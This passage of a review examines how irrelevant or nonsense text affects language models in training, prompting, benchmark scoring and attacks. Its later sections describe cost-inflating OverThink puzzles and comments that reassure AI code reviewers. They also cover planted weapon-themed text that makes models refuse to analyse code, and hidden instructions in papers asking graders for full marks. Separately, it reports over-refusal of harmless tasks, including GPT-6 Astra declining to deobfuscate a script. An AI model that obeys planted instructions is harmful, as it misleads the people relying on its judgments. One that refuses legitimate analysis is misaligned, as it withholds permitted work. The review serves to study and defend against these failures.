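All three models belong to the Qwen family, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is known to improve after changes that seem unrelated to math ability. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* found that placeholder text from the typesetting program LaTeX raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt, without any training. *Spurious Rewards*, by the same team, found that GRPO with randomly assigned rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

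*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the gains from random rewards mostly did not carry over to Llama or Olmo models. Researchers disagree about what caused the gains. A bias in GRPO may strengthen habits the model already had, such as reasoning in code. The model may also have memorised parts of the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A gain on this model and this test is therefore weak evidence that a training method would help other models. LoPE's results for the two Qwen3 models are less open to this objection, but a test on another model family would be more convincing.

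### Which kinds of nonsense help

Huang and colleagues also tried other kinds of text on the 1.7B model and compared them by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 25 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

Lorem Ipsum, which had a perplexity of 25, led to an average score of 39.8%, compared with 38.2% for plain retries. Common Latin words in random order (perplexity 51) and real Latin sentences filtered to a perplexity of 20 to 30 both led to scores above 39.6%. Random characters (perplexity 493) did worse than these three texts, and random tokens (perplexity about 460,000) made training worse. Random tokens also changed the model's internal representation of the question much more than the other texts did.

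The team concludes that good nonsense should be Latin-like and fairly predictable. The evidence for predictability is reasonable, although it comes from one small model. The evidence for Latin is weaker because it rests mainly on a comparison in which common English words (85) did worse than imitation Latin (91). The pseudo-words that Zhang and colleagues used to disturb answers are probably closer to random characters, which were less useful, than to Lorem Ipsum.

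### Deleting words instead of adding them

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Less Noise, More Voice* that many failures come from a few words in the prompt that interfere with the model's reasoning. Their method, LENS, takes questions that the model gets right less than half the time and deletes the 1% to 5% of tokens whose probability has changed most since training began. The model then answers the shortened question eight times. If it does better than before, LENS moves the correct answers into the original group of answers and trains the model on them as answers to the full question.

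The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, in percent. The middle column is the fairest baseline, since LENS also takes extra answers on hard questions.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with twice as many answers | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.0 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.5 | 30.1 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 42.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.4 | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.5 | 52.0 | 53.4 |

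LENS did best with all five models, including one outside the Qwen family. It also raised scores on science and general reasoning tests. But the deletions improved answers for only about 20% of prompts, so most of the deleted tokens probably did not cause the failures.

If both adding Latin and deleting words help, the benefit may come mainly from varying the prompt. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) supports this idea. In its experiments, a model continued solutions that weaker models had begun. Most of these beginnings were useless or wrong, but training with them still improved the results. Beginnings from closely related models helped less, apparently because they were too similar to what the model would have written itself.

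The variation can also come from numerical noise. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes inserting random lists of numbers where tokens would normally go, which makes the early steps of the model's reasoning more varied. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, Bai, Wang and colleagues add noise to the model's weights while it generates answers, then train the model without the noise.

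### Training on varied instructions

Other researchers vary the prompt with meaningful text. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with 13 to 35 prompt templates. Some templates asked for reasoning inside special tags, some asked the model to check its work, and others left the format open. All the answers in a group used the same template so that their rewards were comparable, but each training step mixed groups with different templates.

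The table gives percent accuracy over all the test questions. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with looser limits on how far the model may change. It is the closer baseline because PrAg-PO uses the same limits.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Varied templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

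Lu and colleagues tested each model at intervals during training and reported its best result. This tends to select scores that are high by chance, especially in the runs with varied templates, which produced more results to choose from because they lasted longer before performance collapsed. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version with the best average across benchmarks scored 60.7% on this measure, the same as DAPO.

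Varying the prompt had to be combined with a reward for following each template's format. Without that reward, the model largely ignored the instructions, scored lower throughout and collapsed after about 1,500 steps, whereas with it the model kept improving for more than 2,000 steps.

Varied prompts may also speed up learning without raising the final score. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote alternative prompts for training Qwen3-4B. After one round, the model scored 48.9% on AIME 2026, compared with 45.8% for ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, both methods reached 53.3%. In *P^2O* (2026), a prompt search produced templates for hard questions. They helped most on questions that the model had always answered wrong without a template. These templates contain advice, so their success is weak evidence about the effects of nonsense.

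### Training models to ignore irrelevant passages

LoPE uses Lorem Ipsum to find answers, but removes this irrelevant text before the model learns from those answers. It therefore does not teach the model to ignore irrelevant text. That requires a different kind of training.

An early example is *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), about models that answer questions using passages from a search tool. Random passages lowered accuracy dramatically, and on two sets of questions even a good search tool lowered it overall. The researchers tried two remedies. One used a small separate model to identify irrelevant passages and left the main model unchanged. The other trained the main model to judge when to use the search results, which made it more robust to irrelevant passages and improved its overall performance, including on questions that take several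 steps.

The later training experiments on GSM-DC and NoisyBench, and those of Rodionov and colleagues, mostly reduced the harm from irrelevant text but didn't always remove it. All of them trained the model on prompts that contained the irrelevant text. LENS also trains the model on the full question, including the supposedly harmful words.

### Why nonsense can help in training and do harm in use

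A training program can discard failed attempts, but a user usually gets one answer and may not know whether it is right. In a hypothetical example, nonsense lowers the chance of a correct answer on an easy question and raises it on a hard one.

| Question | Chance of success per attempt: plain | Chance of success per attempt: with nonsense | At least one success in 24: plain | At least one success in 24: with nonsense |
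|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 21% | 71% |

Adding nonsense lowers average accuracy from 30.5% to 27.5% for someone who asks each question once. In training, it more than triples the chance of finding a right answer to the hard question. The loss on the easy question hardly matters there, and LoPE would almost never cause that loss, because it adds nonsense only after eight plain attempts have failed. Nonsense also can't lower accuracy much on questions the model already has a near-zero chance of answering correctly.

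This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that pseudo-words helped on some questions and hurt on others. The experiments used different models and different nonsense, so the match is only suggestive. Researchers could test it directly by asking one model the same questions many times, with and without Lorem Ipsum, and checking whether the chance of success rises on the questions that LoPE rescues. Repeating the test after training would also show whether LoPE makes a model's answers more or less stable when a user's prompt contains irrelevant text.

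## Uses and abuses in practice

In a training program, one team controls the whole prompt and can discard bad results. In everyday use, irrelevant text may come from a user who wants better answers, a developer who wants a higher published score, or an outsider who wants a model to make mistakes, run up a bill or refuse a task. Users mostly gain nothing from it. Developers can raise their scores by a few misleading points by choosing among prompts, and outsiders seem to have made at least one leading model refuse to analyse their code.

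### Users who want better answers

Popular tricks include giving the model an expert role, insulting it, offering it a tip and threatening it. The evidence doesn't support any of them as a general way to raise accuracy. Expert roles gave no consistent benefit in tests by Basil and colleagues. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that tips and threats had no meaningful effect on overall performance on difficult benchmarks. Performance on some individual questions changed dramatically, but the team found no reliable way to predict which questions a prompt would help. Rudeness slightly improved GPT-4o's accuracy, but the researchers who found this told Quiroz-Gutierrez that more advanced models might disregard tone.

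A useless prompting trick can easily seem to work. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and a user adds a threat only after the plain prompt has failed. Even if the threat does nothing, the second answer will be right half the time, just as it would be if the user had repeated the plain prompt. When it is right, the user will probably credit the threat.

Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* page recommends task-specific instructions instead of a persona. Leaving reasoning on also removed much of the harm from pseudo-words. Starting a new conversation for an unrelated question should help, because a series of earlier questions disturbed answers more than pseudo-words did. However, nobody tested this directly.

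Varying the prompt with nonsense might help in one case, when a model keeps getting a problem wrong and a programmer can check each answer with automatic tests, so that a failed attempt does little harm. LoPE varies prompts this way, but its results come from training small models.

### What 10,000 irrelevant tokens cost

Companies charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same prices. At those prices, 10,000 irrelevant tokens add $0.08 to a request, which raises the cost of a 200-token question with a 500-token answer from about $0.02 to about $0.10. A company that sends 1,000 such requests a day would pay about $29,000 more a year.

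The same 10,000 tokens cost $0.02 with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model. OpenAI also sells caching, which stores text so that later requests can reuse it at a lower price. Storing 10,000 tokens for 30 minutes costs $0.10 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and each reuse costs $0.004. Caching suits a long system prompt that stays the same, but not web pages that change with every question.

For $0.08, the user could instead have the model answer the plain question nearly four more times. Taking the most common of several answers is better supported by evidence than any of the tricks above. It recovered most of the accuracy that Codex lost to off-topic sentences, although that test used 20 answers per problem. The added text can also make the answer longer, which increases the cost.

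### Developers who want a higher score

Developers who publish benchmark scores often choose the prompts too. When they try many prompts and report the highest score, that score tends to be partly luck, so a weaker model can rank above a better one.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. A model always gets 250 of them right, always gets 50 wrong and gets the other 200 right half the time, so its true accuracy is 70%. Its developer tries 50 prompts, none of which affects its true accuracy, and publishes the best score. That score will be about 73% on average, which is higher than the average score of a rival with a true accuracy of 72% whose developer tried only one prompt.

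Prompts can also have real effects that favour one model. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that the choice of prompt changed the models' ranking and the gaps between them. Qwen3 4B gained the most, and with its best prompt it matched several leading models tested with the standard prompt. Reasoning models gained little. Most of the benefit came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which is relevant text, so these results show the effect of unequal prompting rather than of irrelevant additions.

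*One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulates how far a developer could exploit the choice of prompt on a leaderboard where contributors may choose their own. The leaderboard ranks embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The researchers gave one model its best prompt and the others either their worst or their default prompts. Both arrangements changed the rankings. The worst-prompt version is an upper limit for a public leaderboard, where contributors can't control their rivals' prompts, but it could happen in a paper whose authors test every model themselves.

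Small changes in score can cause large changes in rank. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tests 15 models using three prompts that differ in how specific they are. Some models moved by as many as seven places in the overall ranking. But scores in the middle of the table were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places, and the best and worst groups stayed separate with all three prompts. Publishing groups of roughly equal models would therefore be more accurate than publishing exact ranks.

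### How to report a score

A developer could make a score much easier to interpret by publishing five things:

- the full prompt, including the system prompt and any solved examples, and the rules for scoring the answers
- the number of prompts the developer tried and how they chose among them
- the score on questions that played no part in choosing the prompt
- the average and range over several prompts that the developer fixed before the test
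- the share of questions that the model gets right with every prompt

Publishing the prompt lets other people repeat the test, but it takes the separate questions to correct a lucky score. Testing several prompts shows how much a comparison depends on wording, and the last item reveals unstable answers that an average would hide.

A comparison of models should give each one the same prompts or the same amount of searching for a good prompt. Testing on separate questions doesn't correct for unequal effort, because a carefully chosen prompt may really improve a model. A company that plans to use that prompt in a product has good reason to measure its effect.

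Testing five prompts four times each takes as many runs as testing one prompt 20 times. The result for each prompt is noisier, but the experiment shows whether the score holds up when the wording changes. Experimenters shouldn't put much weight on which prompt scores highest with so few runs per prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that small fluctuations can reorder prompts with similar average scores.

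Official guidance is at an early stage. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. NIST took comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results.

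### Outsiders who cause wrong or expensive answers

An outsider may write a web page, document or program that the model reads along with the user's question. Irrelevant text is a poor way to cause a particular mistake, because its effects differ from model to model and it sometimes corrects a wrong answer. Even CatAttack's additions at most doubled DeepSeek R1's low error rate. An outsider who can insert text would do more damage with a false statement about the subject.

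Rajeev and colleagues note that researchers have also used meaningless strings to get past models' safety training. Such strings have raised or lowered the marks that automatic essay graders give, according to *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021).

Making a model's answer more expensive to generate is easier than making it wrong. CatAttack's additions seemed to lengthen some responses. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) produced much larger increases by hiding unrelated but laborious puzzles in material that a model would read. The model worked on the puzzle in its reasoning and then answered the user's question correctly. Its reasoning became up to 46 times as long on questions about Wikipedia passages and up to 13 times as long on another set of factual questions.

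If a model normally writes 500 tokens of reasoning, a 46-fold increase brings it to 23,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, the reasoning would cost $0.92 instead of $0.02. The user might notice only a delay, because the answer stays the same and companies often hide the reasoning. On a free or flat-rate service, the company that runs the application pays the extra cost.

The team also tested coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, by putting puzzles in instruction files and code, and found increases of up to 17-fold. The agents were real products, but the team wrote the projects for the experiment. Existing defences mostly failed or made the models worse at their tasks. A limit on reasoning would cap the increase, but a model that reaches the limit may return an incomplete answer or none.

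OverThink is a borderline case of irrelevant text because its puzzles have nothing to do with the question, but the attack also includes instructions to solve them. CatAttack's trivia contains no instructions, which may be one reason it had a much smaller effect on output length.

### Alarming text that makes models refuse

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse a harmless one because of dangerous text elsewhere in the prompt. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes tests that combined harmless questions with several retrieved passages. Harmless passages had little effect on how often Llama 3 8B refused. Mixtures such as one harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled its refusal rate, and adding more harmful passages raised it further. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reports that an attacker could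 use false alarms of this kind to block a legitimate user's requests. Its experiments ran on local computers and affected no online service.

By 2026, people were putting irrelevant text into working software. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) described a script from a collection of browser fingerprinting code, which identifies visitors by small differences in how their browsers draw graphics. Some of the script's functions had unrelated names about poisons and lethal doses.

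The researcher suspected that the names were there to keep AI models from analysing the script, and said so when asking GPT-6 Astra to make the code readable. The model refused, citing safety risks around biological research. A second attempt, with an OpenAI setting called Daybreak Blue, also failed. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, did the task when given the same prompt.

The names were probably not the only cause. The script also contained hidden text that demanded dangerous information and mentioned the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which veritas thinks was meant to stop Chinese models. The names also misdescribe the code, so they are more like the false comments in CodeCrash than pseudo-words. An experimenter could separate these causes by repeatedly giving the model one copy with ordinary names and another without the hidden text.

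In an earlier case, a spyware program began with a long comment about nuclear and biological weapons. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis explaining that if a security tool passes the start of the file to a language model, the model might refuse or become confused before it reaches the harmful code. Conventional detection methods still work, and the analysis gives no example of a tool that the trick fooled.

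Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes how attackers have also used comments in code to assure AI reviewers that the code is safe. In the company's first tests, on short pieces of code, these comments made most of the less advanced models more likely to flag the code. Cloudflare then began a larger test with whole scripts, since attackers sometimes spread their comments through a file.

These cases show that attackers are trying to influence AI reviewers, but they give little evidence of how often it works. The refusals to analyse the fingerprinting script came from two attempts with one company's model. That script came from a crawl of 10,000 websites, but the researcher opened it because its test image was attractive, not while searching for alarming text, so the crawl doesn't show how common such scripts are. The evidence that outsiders can use irrelevant text to cause wrong answers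 or higher bills comes from experiments, not from attacks on working services.

### How prompt injection differs

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in material that a model will read, hoping the model will obey it. An irrelevant addition contains no instruction and disturbs the model in some other way. The hidden text in the fingerprinting script looks like a prompt injection, but its author gains if the model refuses to continue, not if it writes a guide to weapons. A model that firmly rejects dangerous commands is therefore safer against prompt injection but may be easier to stop with alarming text, unless it can ignore the text and continue the task.

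Some researchers have used prompt injection to get favourable reviews, hiding instructions in their manuscripts. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *This is an Excellent Paper*. In about 40,000 trials, models marked 72 student essays and 72 research papers out of ten, with and without a hidden instruction to give full marks.

The instructions raised the scores given by the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark. GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly 20 points, or about two marks. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the stronger models, as its scores rose by more than 10 points when a long instruction came at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper. On the stronger models, a long paragraph that claimed absolute authority had more than twice the effect of a single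 sentence.

The stronger models mentioned the hidden instruction in only 1.4% of trials, so a teacher could not rely on them to report cheating. The small average increase may be partly due to the extra text itself, because the experiment compared altered papers only with unaltered ones. Adding an unrelated paragraph of the same length to another set of copies would show how much of the increase came from the instruction.
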